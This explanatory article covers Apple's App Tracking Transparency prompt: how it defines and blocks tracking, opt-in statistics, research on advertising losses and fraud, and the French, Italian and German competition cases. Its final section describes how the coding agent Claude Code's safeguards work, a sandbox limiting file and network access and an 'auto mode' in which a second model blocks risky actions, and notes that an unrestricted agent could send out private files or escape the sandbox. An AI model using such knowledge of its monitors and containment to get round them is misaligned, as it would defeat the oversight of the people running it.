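Permissions for location, photos and contacts control what an app can read on the phone. In April 2021, Apple added a prompt for tracking, which mostly happens on the servers of advertising companies that combine data about a person from many apps. iOS can withhold the identifier that makes tracking easiest, but Apple relies on App Store rules to prevent other methods, and those rules are much harder to enforce.

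### From a permanent number to a prompt

An advertising company that receives data from a thousand apps needs a way to tell which records belong to the same person. Early iPhone apps could use the UDID, a permanent number that identified the device. Apple stopped other developers from using it in 2013, according to *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), a study of tracking in iPhone apps.

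For advertising, Apple instead offered an advertising identifier, the IDFA. It is a random code that is the same in every app on the phone, but the user can reset it. Apple also provides a vendor identifier, the IDFV, which is the same only in apps from one company. A game studio can use the IDFV to recognise a player across its own games, but not in other companies' games.

Until 2021, apps could read the advertising identifier without asking. Anyone who objected had to find a switch called "Limit Ad Tracking" in the phone's settings. Few people change a default. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) estimates that about a fifth of American adults with Apple devices had opted out by April 1, 2021.

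Apple announced in June 2020 that it would reverse the default and make apps ask before tracking people, under a system it calls App Tracking Transparency. Stratechery's *Data and Definitions* notes that Apple spent only 20 seconds on the subject at its developer conference. In Apple's 2022 developer talk *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, an engineer called privacy "a fundamental human right" and said that people are more likely to trust an app when they have a choice.

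The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom already required consent for most tracking of this kind, but Kollnig and colleagues argue that many apps ignored it and regulators rarely enforced it. Advertisers had known since 2016 that stricter rules would apply from May 2018, so Apple's prompt should have had much less effect in Europe than it did.

### What Apple counts as tracking

Apple defines tracking as linking a person's data from an app with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline records to target adverts or measure their results. The definition also covers giving a person's data, for any purpose, to a data broker, a company that sells information about people it has no direct dealings with.

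Apple's talk explains the definition using an imaginary app for finding places nearby:

- The app stores the fact that a user searched for waffles and later shows them an advert for breakfast. This isn't tracking, because the company uses only its own data.
- The same company has a second app, where the user has shown an interest in tacos. It combines the two records to advertise a taco truck. This isn't tracking either.
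- A food-delivery company sends the first app's owner the user's email address and the fact that they often order late at night. The owner matches the address to its own records and advertises a restaurant that serves breakfast all day. This is tracking, and the app needs permission. Scrambling the email address before matching it makes no difference.
- The company's server sends a data broker a list of accounts interested in waffles. This is tracking too, even though the user's phone never contacted the broker.

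Developers are also responsible for the libraries in their apps. A library that only reports how adverts perform inside one app doesn't need permission. But if the library passes the data to an advertising network that combines it with data from other companies' apps, the developer must ask the user, even if the developer gets only totals.

Kollnig and colleagues object that this definition depends on who owns the apps. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, defines tracking as following a person across different contexts, and someone's taco searches and waffle searches could well be different contexts. Under Apple's definition, a company with dozens of apps can combine their data without asking, while a developer with one app has to ask before using anyone else's data. The researchers warn that this gives companies a reason to merge. It also favours Apple,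 which sells adverts itself and whose App Store collected permanent device numbers that other developers could not read. Competition authorities later took up the unequal treatment. France fined Apple in 2025, and in 2026 Apple agreed to change its rules in Germany.

### What iOS enforces and what only the rules forbid

Apps request permission to track the same way they request other iPhone permissions. The prompt is for permission to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites" and includes the developer's reason. The user can choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". An app can ask only once unless the user deletes and reinstalls it.

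Developers choose when the prompt appears, so a game can ask right after the player completes a level. Apple doesn't let them withhold features from people who refuse. It also doesn't let apps show the prompt to anyone under 18, or to people who have turned off all tracking requests on their phone.

If the user refuses, iOS returns a string of zeros in place of the advertising identifier. An app that never asks doesn't get the identifier either. Like the empty calendar that Android gives a legacy app, the zeros let old apps keep running without code changes. The rule therefore applied to every app on a phone as soon as the phone had iOS 14.5.

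The other ways of recognising a person are harder to block:

| Method | Apple's rule after a refusal | What iOS does |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising identifier | Forbidden | Returns zeros |
| Matching email addresses with another company | Forbidden | Cannot see it on the companies' servers |
| Fingerprinting | Forbidden, even if the user allows tracking | Still provides many of the device details it relies on |
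| Vendor identifier within one company's apps | Allowed | Provides the identifier |

Fingerprinting can single out one phone by combining many ordinary details. *Formal Analysis of the API Proxy Problem* (2023) lists several that iPhone apps could read, including the phone's model, its name, the mobile carrier, the time zone, the language setting and the amount of free storage. Millions of phones are set to the same time zone, but far fewer also have the same model, carrier and free space. Apps also need these details for harmless reasons, such as when a video app checks free storage before a download. If Apple put each detail behind a prompt, users would face many technical questions, most of them unrelated to tracking.

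The wording "Ask App Not to Track" is therefore accurate. Choosing it turns off one identifier, and for other forms of tracking it is a request that the developer has to respect.

### One advert, before and after a refusal

The advertising identifier was valuable because it connected an advert in one app with a purchase in another. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, give the example of a Nike advert on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Before the change, it worked like this:

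1. Someone sees an advert for a shoe on Instagram and taps it. Meta records the tap with the phone's advertising identifier.
2. The Nike app opens, and the person buys the shoe.
3. Nike's app sends Meta a record of the purchase with the same identifier.
4. Meta matches the two records. It can tell Nike that the advert led to a sale, and use the purchase to decide who should see similar adverts.

Each app has to ask separately. If the person refuses tracking in either one, the identifier is missing and Meta cannot use it to make the match at step 4. Meta still knows that someone tapped the advert, and Nike knows that someone bought a shoe. Meta responded by replacing the missing sales in its reports with "modeled" ones, which are statistical estimates. Nike therefore has less reliable information about whether its adverts work, and Meta learns less about who buys shoes.

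Nike could still send Meta the customer's email address to compare with its own users' addresses. Apple's rules forbid this without permission, but nothing on the phone would reveal it if Nike's servers sent the address directly to Meta's.

Apple offered advertisers replacements that don't identify the user. SKAdNetwork reports that an advert led someone to install an app, and the developer can add a "conversion value", a number that stands for something the new user did, such as making a purchase. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) explains that developers have 24 hours to report a new value. A player who first spends money several weeks after installing a game may therefore go uncounted, which is a problem for free games that earn most of their income from a few loyal players. Apple's Private Click Measurement does a similar job when an advert in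 an app leads to a website.

### Seven months' delay

Apple planned to require the prompt from the release of iOS 14 in autumn 2020, which gave advertisers about three months to prepare. In late August, Facebook warned that the update "may render Audience Network so ineffective" on iOS 14 that the service, which places adverts in other companies' apps, might not be worth offering there. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2020) noted that Audience Network had reportedly paid publishers and developers more than $1.5 billion in 2018, and that publishers were worried too. The Daily Star reported that advertising companies expected most people to refuse.

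On September 3, Apple postponed the requirement to early 2021 (Gurman, 2020, *Apple delays iPhone ad tracking changes that rattled industry*). Apple said it wanted to give developers "the time they need to make the necessary changes" (ITPro, 2020, *Apple delays iOS 14 privacy changes after Facebook pressure*). Developers could use the prompt from September, but they had little reason to because they could still read the identifier without asking.

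Human rights and privacy organisations wrote to Apple to object to the delay. They pointed out that people would lack the protection in the weeks around the US elections, when campaigns could use their data to show them personalised political adverts. According to Fortune (2020), Jane Horvath, Apple's head of privacy, replied in November that the delay was for developers' benefit.

Apple's explanation is plausible, but Apple didn't give all developers the same consideration. Limited photo access arrived on schedule with iOS 14, while many developers were still finishing their updates. The tracking prompt threatened the income of much larger companies, which objected publicly. Apple did use some of the extra time to improve its replacements for the identifier. In February 2021 it confirmed that enforcement would begin with iOS 14.5 and offered advertisers SKAdNetwork 2.2 and Private Click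 Measurement, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines for App Tracking Transparency* (2021).

Apple released iOS 14.5 on April 26, 2021, ten months after the announcement. Few people installed it at first, but Aridor and colleagues show that adoption rose suddenly about five weeks later, when Apple began encouraging people to update. Most Apple users had the new rule by October.

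### Why opt-in rates disagree

Early reports put the share of people who refused tracking anywhere between 60% and 95%. Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator, meaning the group that each percentage is based on. Kraft and colleagues, who had data from a company that buys advertising space in apps, break the figure down for the United States on March 31, 2022:

| Step | Share at this step | Share of all Apple users left |
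|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| They have not turned off all tracking requests | 54% | 50% |
| The app shows them the prompt | 93% | 47% |
| They choose "Allow" | 36% | 17% |

Apps could therefore track 17% of users, although 36% of those who saw a prompt had agreed. A year earlier, just before iOS 14.5, apps could track 74%. On Android, where Google had made no such change, the figure stayed at about 94%.

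These percentages are weighted by the number of adverts, so someone who spends hours a day in free games counts for more than someone who rarely opens an app. This makes the percentages more useful for estimating advertising income than for learning what a typical person chose.

Researchers sometimes confuse the share of people who refused the prompt with the share of all users whom apps could not track. Aridor and colleagues, relying on press reports and analytics companies, write that 80 to 85% of people who saw the prompt refused. In Kraft's data, 64% of people who saw it refused. The higher figure is close to the 83% of all users whom apps could not track, a group that includes children and people who never saw a prompt.

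The opt-in rate among people who see the prompt also depends on who has already turned off tracking requests. Across 19 countries, Kraft and colleagues found that where more people had left requests on, a smaller share of those asked said yes. They suggest that people who care most about privacy turn off all requests, so apps ask a more willing group. The measurement company AppsFlyer (2025) announced that opt-in rates had climbed steadily since 2021. If its figure covers only people who saw a prompt, the rise doesn't necessarily mean that apps can track more of the public.

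Opt-in reduced the share of users that apps could track much more in some countries than in others. The share fell by 24 percentage points in Indonesia, 55 points in the United States, and 46 points on average across the 19 countries.

### What apps sent after a refusal

Kollnig and colleagues tested both the policy's block on the identifier and its ban on other tracking methods. They had downloaded iPhone apps from the UK App Store before iOS 14. In October 2021, they downloaded those apps again if the developers had updated them for the new rules. This gave them 1,759 pairs of old and new versions, of which 1,685 worked in their tests.

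The researchers ran the old version of each app on an iPhone that allowed tracking and the new version on an iPhone set to refuse all tracking requests. They ran each app for 30 seconds without touching the screen and recorded what it sent over the internet.

The block on the advertising identifier worked. Among the old versions, 26% sent the identifier to a server, and none of the new ones did. Many developers had apparently given up on using it, since about half of the new apps contained the code needed to read it, but only a quarter of all apps had declared that they might ask for permission.

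The rest of the tracking industry's equipment stayed in place. The typical app contained three tracking libraries before and after, and the average number of tracking companies' web addresses that an app contacted rose from 4.0 to 4.7. Apps also kept sending details that could help with fingerprinting:

| Detail sent | Old versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Language and region | 85.7% | 90.1% |
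| iOS version | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| iPhone model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Mobile carrier | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Name of the iPhone | 2.5% | 4.2% |

These figures don't show how many apps used the details for fingerprinting. Developers need the phone's model and iOS version to investigate crashes, but it is harder to think of a good reason to send the phone's name, which often includes the owner's name. The old and new versions of the apps were also far enough apart for many other things to have changed.

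A smaller test, Lockdown Privacy's *Does it stop third-party tracking?* (2021), similarly found that refusing made no difference to the number of active trackers in ten of the App Store's top apps. Lockdown Privacy offers its own app for dealing with trackers, so it had an interest in this finding, but Kollnig's much larger sample supports it. Refusing still had some use, because a tracking company has more trouble connecting data to a person without the identifier.

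Nine of the apps in Kollnig's study, however, replaced Apple's identifier with one from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Each app contacted a Umeng server, which computed an identifier from the phone's details and sent it back. Different apps on the same phone received the same identifier, so they could use it much as they had used Apple's, although Apple's rules forbid this.

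The researchers reported the apps to Apple on November 17, 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others contacted a new Umeng address and had added a layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer read the messages. The messages were about the same size as before. The researchers also tried about ten apps on iOS 15 and did not see the same behaviour. Apple may have fixed the problem there, or the sample may have been too small to reveal it.

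Nine apps are only about 0.5% of the sample, but the sample came from the UK store, where few apps are likely to use Umeng. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that China's large technology companies were testing an identifier called CAID, promoted by the China Advertising Association, to get around Apple's rules.

More recent studies have compared what developers declare with what their apps do. Apple now has developers include a privacy manifest, a file that states whether the app tracks people. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined 84 apps with manifests on Apple's Vision Pro headset and found that 23 declared no tracking but sent data to known tracking companies. It calls this a direct contradiction, which may be too strong because some of the data went to analytics services such as Mixpanel, and Apple's rules allow analytics that don't combine data from different companies. The description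 is better supported for apps that contacted DoubleClick, Google's advertising service.

*Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2025) looked at 852 apps available for both iPhones and Android. About 40% sent a device's advertising identifier to advertisers even though their store page said they didn't. The share was lower on Apple's store than on Google's. An app on an up-to-date iPhone could send the identifier only if its user had tapped "Allow", so these iPhone apps had misinformed people on the store page but had not bypassed Apple's block. They earned about 10% more from advertising than they would have without the identifier.

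Developers also seem to have collected more data of their own. In July 2026, Reinhold Kesler published a longer version of his study of more than 580,000 iPhone apps from 2021, which the trade site PPC Land summarised. Among the apps still in the store in 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data tied to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Part of this increase must come from better reporting, because far more apps had filled in Apple's privacy labels by then. But apps launched after the prompt also disclosed collecting such data more often than older apps did, especially names and email addresses. Developers need an email address to create a user's account, but companies can also use it to match people across apps, and iOS shows no prompt when a user types one in.

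### What the prompt cost advertisers and developers

When Meta reported its results for the last quarter of 2021, it estimated that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue over the following year. 9to5Mac cites a later estimate of $12.8 billion for 2022. Both figures depend on an assumption about what Meta would have earned without the changes. A separate 2021 Financial Times estimate of nearly $10 billion covered the combined losses of Facebook, Snap, Twitter and YouTube. Kollnig and colleagues note that the newspaper also reported companies saying the effect was "less than feared".

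Apps that showed adverts lost income too. In February 2022, American advertisers paid 51% more to reach someone they could track than someone they could not. Kraft and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect on the average price of an advert. If an advert costs 1.00 for an untrackable user and 1.51 for a trackable one, the average before and after the change was:

- Before: 74% × 1.51 + 26% × 1.00 = 1.38
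- After: 17% × 1.51 + 83% × 1.00 = 1.09

The average price therefore fell by 21%. This is an estimate rather than a record of what developers earned, because the calculation applies the 2022 price difference to both dates. Koschella, one of the three researchers, also runs an advertising company, but other evidence suggests losses of a similar size. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) estimates that adverts in the EU lost 23.3% of their price on average when advertisers could not track the viewer. Developers also told the UK's competition authority that their revenue had fallen by 25 to 30% or more.

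The largest estimate comes from a study of online shops by Aridor and colleagues, who compared two kinds of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. One kind targeted people likely to buy something on the advertiser's site, which requires data from outside Meta. The other targeted people likely to click, which Meta can observe itself. After iOS 14.5, the share of viewers who clicked fell by 37% in the purchase-targeted campaigns relative to the click-targeted ones. Advertisers moved some of their budgets to Google.

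The researchers then followed the revenue of online shops for 18 months. Revenue at shops that had relied heavily on Meta's adverts fell 39% relative to shops that had relied on them less. Small shops suffered most, mainly because they found fewer new customers. The version accepted by the journal *Management Science*, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025), puts the relative loss in revenue at 8 to 40%, depending on the method.

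Even the lower end would hurt a small business, but the range is too wide to rely on the 39% figure alone. That figure is also a difference between two groups of shops. If a customer stopped seeing one shop's adverts and bought from another that relied less on Meta, the comparison counts both the first shop's loss and the second shop's gain. The total loss to online shopping was therefore probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

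Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, reach a much more reassuring conclusion about app developers. They collected data on all apps in Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change, using Android apps for comparison. Fewer new iPhone apps appeared at first, but the number of apps soon recovered, and developers did not leave the store in greater numbers. They found no sign in reviews that apps had become worse or less used. They revised the paper in June 2026 and still found that the predictions of serious harm had been wrong.

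The two results are compatible, because Aridor's team measured the sales of businesses that buy adverts, and Cheyre's team counted apps. A developer who loses a fifth of their advertising income may still keep the app in the store, since removing it would lose them the rest. Cheyre's results are good evidence that the app market survived, but they don't show how much income some developers lost.

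Developers also did not make up the loss by charging users. Kesler found that, compared with Android, the prompt raised the share of iPhone apps with an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points and the share offering in-app purchases by 0.10 points.

### Fewer fraud complaints

Most of the economic research measures what companies lost. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) looked for a benefit to users. Fraud might fall if companies share less personal data, because criminals can use that data to impersonate people or break into their accounts.

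The researchers compared American postal areas with more and fewer iPhones, because the prompt protected only iPhone users. After the prompt's release, areas where the iPhone's share of smartphones was 10 percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before then, complaints had followed similar trends in both kinds of area. The decline was concentrated in complaints about frauds that depend on personal data, such as identity theft, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed.

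The team also studied a change in the opposite direction. In 2017, the United States repealed privacy rules for internet providers before the rules took effect. Fraud then rose in areas served by providers with poor data practices. This makes it less likely that the first result only reflects some other difference between areas with many iPhones and areas with few.

In the revised version from August 2025, the researchers estimate that the prompt reduced fraud losses by roughly $274 million a year. That is about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2024, and far less than the revenue Meta expected to lose. The two kinds of loss are not equivalent, however, because money that advertisers spend elsewhere stays in the economy, while fraud victims lose what is stolen from them. The researchers could not trace any data from an app to a criminal. They did find that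 discussion of iPhones and Apple on criminal web forums dropped after the change and that prices for stolen mobile and financial data rose, which would be expected if such data had become scarcer. They describe this evidence as "not definitive".

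## How competition authorities challenged Apple's tracking prompt

European Union law already required most apps to ask people before tracking them for advertising. When Apple added its own prompt in April 2021, many apps had to ask twice, while Apple did not have to show the prompt for its own adverts. Advertising and media companies complained to competition authorities in several countries. France and Italy fined Apple, and Germany secured a redesign, which came five and a half years after the original prompt.

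Competition authorities do not usually rule on privacy controls, but they became involved with Apple's tracking prompt because EU law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for instance by imposing unfair terms on businesses that depend on it. The law firm Steptoe writes that such a company can apparently face heavy fines under EU law for an "overzealous" approach to privacy.

### The complaint in France

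On October 23, 2020, six months before the prompt's release, four French advertising associations complained about it to the country's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, and asked for emergency measures. The authority refused the measures on March 17, 2021, 40 days before the release, but kept investigating. An association of online publishers filed a further complaint in 2022.

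Apple could have changed the prompt most easily in those 40 days, before anyone had answered it or developers had designed their apps around it. But postponing the prompt until the legal dispute ended would have left people without its protection for four more years. On March 31, 2025, the authority fined Apple €150 million for its conduct between April 2021 and July 2023.

### Why the French authority objected

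Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025) first found that Apple dominates the distribution of iPhone apps. Apple's store was the only one through which developers could distribute iPhone apps until the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large digital companies, took effect. A newspaper that disliked the tracking prompt therefore had to accept it or give up its iPhone app.

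The authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim and that Apple could go further than the law required. But a dominant company's rules must also be necessary for their aim and proportionate to it, and the authority found that Apple's prompt, as designed and implemented, was neither.

The first problem was that an answer to Apple's prompt did not count as valid consent under EU data protection law. Developers could add only a sentence or two of explanation, so they still needed a window of their own. Most publishers use a consent management platform for this, which is software that asks for consent in the form the law requires. Someone opening a newspaper's app might go through these steps:

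1. The newspaper's own window asks whether it may use their data for personalised adverts.
2. If they agree, Apple's prompt asks whether the app may track them.
3. If they agree again, the newspaper can use the phone's advertising identifier. If they refuse either request, it cannot.

A user can therefore refuse tracking once but has to agree to it twice. If half of all users agreed to each request, and their two answers were unrelated, only a quarter would agree to both. In practice, someone who accepts the first request is probably more likely to accept the second, so the drop would be smaller, but a second request can only reduce the number who consent. The authority concluded that this imbalance made the prompt less neutral and the apps too complicated to use.

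Apple argued that its prompt used simple, standard wording to help people understand their choice, and that changing it to satisfy competition law would weaken the protection. The authority rejected the second argument on the advice of France's privacy regulator, the CNIL. The CNIL said "a marginal improvement" to the prompt would let apps obtain valid consent through it while keeping refusal as easy as agreement. This advice carries weight because the CNIL's job is to protect personal data and it had no advertising revenue at stake, although nobody had tested the improved prompt on users.

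The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, took Apple's side on this point. It accused EU competition authorities of threatening to "roll back privacy protections" on the iPhone, and welcomed the prompt for giving people direct control over tracking. But the French authority did not object to that control, and the CNIL's proposal would have kept it. EPIC's warning applies better to the details of a redesign, since small changes in wording can affect how many people agree to tracking.

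### Whether Apple followed its own rule

The French authority also found that Apple had applied its conditions in a discriminatory way. Small publishers rely heavily on data from other companies to sell adverts, while Apple has large amounts of data from its own services, which the tracking prompt does not cover. Apple did not ask for consent before collecting data for adverts in its App Store until iOS 15 in September 2021, five months after the prompt was introduced.

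Apple's defence depends on its definition of tracking. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $162 Million Fine Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025), Apple said the prompt was "about one thing: tracking". Apple does not combine its users' data with other companies' data, so under its own definition it does not track them.

Apple's defence is accurate but does not fully answer the complaint, because Apple wrote the definition of tracking and benefits from it. Tile had made a similar complaint about Apple's Find My.

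The fine did not make Apple change the prompt. MacRumors mentions only two obligations, paying the fine and publishing the decision on Apple's website for seven days. Tsai's blog post *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*, citing the newspaper La Tribune, says a Paris ruling in January 2026 left the feature running.

### Italy's fine

MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025) reports that Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Apple €98.6 million on December 22, 2025. Its reasoning was close to that of the French authority. According to Steptoe, the AGCM accepted that Apple could set stricter privacy rules than the law requires, but found that a less restrictive design was available. It also objected that other companies had to ask users for consent twice.

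The AGCM also examined what Apple gained. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that Apple's advertising business earned more and handled more adverts while its competitors had to follow the stricter rules. This supports the complaint that the rules were unequal, but it is weak evidence that Apple designed the prompt for profit, because Google's advertising business gained too.

### Germany's comparison of two prompts

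In Germany, eight media and advertising associations complained in April 2021, the month of the prompt's release, according to *Anticompetitive Effects of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework* (2026) by ZAW, the German advertising federation and one of the complainants. The country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened its case in June 2022. It sent Apple its preliminary objections on February 13, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Data Protection Rules for Thee But Not for Me*.

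PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of the case. The Bundeskartellamt compared the tracking prompt with the one Apple uses for its own personalised adverts. It thought that the first steered people towards refusing and the second towards agreeing:

- The prompt for other companies' apps showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking". Apple's prompt spoke of "personalised advertising".
- The two prompts gave unequal space to the advantages of sharing data. Some developers showed a screen of their own before the tracking prompt to make up for this.
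- The buttons came in a different order. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, called this "particularly damning". Apple put refusal at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of its own.

Comparing the two prompts makes a stronger case against Apple than the definition of tracking does. Apple could reasonably argue that the prompts covered different uses of data, but that does not explain why the one for its competitors had more alarming language and a less favourable layout.

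The Bundeskartellamt also described how the prompt could benefit Apple financially by pushing developers to charge users. Apple often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of the advertising revenue from free ones. Kesler's study found almost no shift towards charging users, so Apple may have had this motive, but the benefit seems to have been tiny.

### How Apple and the authority settled

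MacRumors' *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025) reports that Apple warned in 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe, and later offered to change the prompt's text and layout. Withdrawal would have hurt users far more than Apple, and neither France nor Germany had objected to a tracking prompt as such. The warning showed how hard it can be to correct a feature that only one company can provide.

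In December 2025, the Bundeskartellamt asked publishers, media groups and regulators what they thought of Apple's offer. Apple World Today (2026) reported in April 2026 that German trade associations said it did not go far enough. The authority made Apple's commitments binding on August 13, 2026, and announced them four days later. It did not fine Apple. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will supervise them and mediate in disputes with developers.

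The commitments give developers three ways to handle the two requests for consent:

- They can combine both requests in Apple's prompt. It must then contain everything that data protection law requires, and a single answer counts for both.
- They can keep two prompts and mention in Apple's that the user has already agreed to the other. If the user refused the first request, the developer may not show Apple's prompt for the same use of data.
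- They can keep two prompts with no connection between them, as before.

The first option largely resolves the French objection, but only for apps whose legal notices fit into Apple's prompt. In *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), the federation ZAW complained that many developers would still need two prompts, and that Apple could continue some uses of data without asking anyone. It also wrote that the authority had clearly found Apple in breach of the law, which would help companies that want to sue for damages. PPC Land reports that the case ended without such a finding. This account fits better with a settlement in which Apple rejected the authority's preliminary view but still offered changes.

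Both sides also quoted selectively from the German privacy regulators. In a statement printed in MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany* (2026), Apple said the regulators shared its opinion that the old prompt was clear and effective. ZAW pointed out that the regulators had not considered Apple's system necessary. According to PPC Land, they welcomed the system as good policy, partly because some developers break the law, but did not think data protection law required it.

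The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said it was "expressly not our aim" to obtain as much consent as possible. Developers would have to accept whatever people chose.

### The new prompt

On September 16, 2026, Apple told developers that the redesigned prompt would arrive with iOS 27.2. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, describes an example that Apple published. Together with the German commitments, it shows what changed:

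| | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites" | "link your app activity with data from other companies' apps, websites" or offline sources |
| **Refusal button** | "Ask App Not to Track" | "Reject" |
| **Developer's explanation** | One or two sentences | Up to 4,000 characters |
| **Further details** | No room for them | A button that can open another page |
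| **Asking again** | Only if the user reinstalls the app | After a year |

The new wording describes the practice more precisely, since "track" can suggest that an app follows someone's location. But "Reject" is less precise than the original button's wording, which showed that refusing was partly a request. That is still true, but people who tap "Reject" may now think they have blocked all tracking.

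The yearly repeat applies throughout the EU, whichever answer the user gave, although people can still turn off all such requests in the settings. It lets people who agreed reconsider, but also gives every app another chance to persuade those who refused. Someone with dozens of apps could see dozens of prompts a year, which could encourage approval fatigue.

The redesigned prompt is the only one available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania. Developers elsewhere in the EU can choose between it and the original, as Mendes (2026) also reports in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*. Reuters wrote in August that the changes would apply in almost all EU countries, which is true only if developers outside those five countries adopt them.

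Apple attributed the changes to agreements with "select European competition authorities" but did not name them. Poland's authority, UOKiK, had opened a case against three Apple companies in November 2025 (*Is Apple restricting competition?*, 2025), and Romania had a case too. Both countries are among the five, which suggests that they obtained similar terms. Reuters's August report still included the French and Italian fines and did not mention any appeal. Apple also faces a lawsuit over the feature in the United Kingdom, according to Tsai.

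### What broke during the change

Developers did not have to update their apps to show the new prompt in the five countries. A developer who summarized Apple's documentation on Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* forum wrote that the function apps already used now brings up the new prompt there. Another developer reported that the new function, which adds the button for further details, crashed an app in the second test version of iOS 27.2.

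People with Italian Apple accounts had a more serious problem. In *ATT*, a thread on the same forum, the developer gquat reported that the tracking prompt never appeared for them on iOS 27.0. The developer tried two accounts on one phone and changed nothing else. The prompt appeared normally with a Spanish account, but with an Italian one, iOS reported within a few milliseconds that the user had not decided, and withheld the advertising identifier.

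Other developers saw the same fault in Instagram and their own apps. It persisted in iOS 27.1, and test versions of iOS 27.2 fixed it. Until then, apps could not get permission from even willing Italian users if they had not already answered. A connection to the legal changes is plausible because the fault was linked to Italy, but Apple did not explain the cause on the forum, and an unrelated regional fault could have had the same effect.

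### How long the correction took

MacRumors dates the release of iOS 27.2 to October 26, 2026. If the redesigned prompt arrived with it as Apple had planned, the timetable was as follows:

| Event | Date | Time since the original prompt's release |
|---|---|---|
| French complaint | October 23, 2020 | 6 months before |
| France refuses emergency measures | March 17, 2021 | 40 days before |
| French fine | March 31, 2025 | 3 years 11 months |
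| Italian fine | December 22, 2025 | Almost 4 years 8 months |
| German commitments | August 13, 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Release of iOS 27.2 | October 26, 2026 | 5 years 6 months |

Apple changed the prompt six years after the complaint. Investigations and negotiations took most of that time, and engineering took little. Apple released the new version ten weeks after the German announcement, though it may have started work earlier, since it had offered changes to the German authority by December 2025.

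The kind of legal remedy also mattered. Apple kept the original prompt for almost 19 months after the French fine. The German settlement imposed no penalty, but it specified the changes, set a four-month deadline and assigned someone to check the result. A company facing only a fine can pay it and keep arguing about what design would be lawful. The earlier fines may still have helped by making a settlement more attractive to Apple.

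The long process allowed the authorities to correct the prompt without removing it, and people kept its protection throughout the dispute. The redesign came too late to make up for publishers' losses since 2021, which is why ZAW's comments about damages matter to them.

Not everyone in the five countries has received the new prompt. Phones with older versions of iOS still show the original, and many iPhones did not yet have iOS 27 in early December 2026. It is also too early to know whether more people will agree to tracking. The measurement company Adjust put the average opt-in rate across the industry at 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year before, according to PPC Land. The rate was already rising under the old prompt, so a further rise would not by itself show that the new wording had persuaded anyone.

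## How coding agents moved away from approving every action

A programmer working with an AI agent can see dozens of permission prompts a day. Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, at first asked for permission before changing a file or running almost any command. Since August 2026, a second AI model has made most of those decisions by default.

### From prompts to an automatic check

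Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval for everything else, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic reasoned that most users were developers, who could tell whether a command was dangerous, but within weeks it noticed approval fatigue.

Anthropic's first remedy, in October 2025, was an optional sandbox for the commands Claude runs. A test script, for example, can change files in the project folder but nowhere else. If the script tries to contact a website, the request goes to a separate program, which checks a list of permitted addresses and asks the user about new ones. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent with open network access could send out private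 files, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing, though other people's projects may need more exceptions. Anthropic later described the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users had to configure each new capability and many tasks needed the network.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced on March 24, 2026, needs less configuration. A second model checks Claude's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic called this a "middle path" between frequent prompts and no prompts.

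| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Code asks before edits, commands and network access |
| October 2025 | Users can turn on a sandbox |
| March 24, 2026 | Auto mode becomes available as a preview for Team customers |
| July 10, 2026 | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14, 2026 | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| Late October 2026 | Auto mode begins to become the default in most other Claude apps |

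Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who had saved a different default kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch. Large organisations and customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services had longer to prepare. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for them too, except in organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law.

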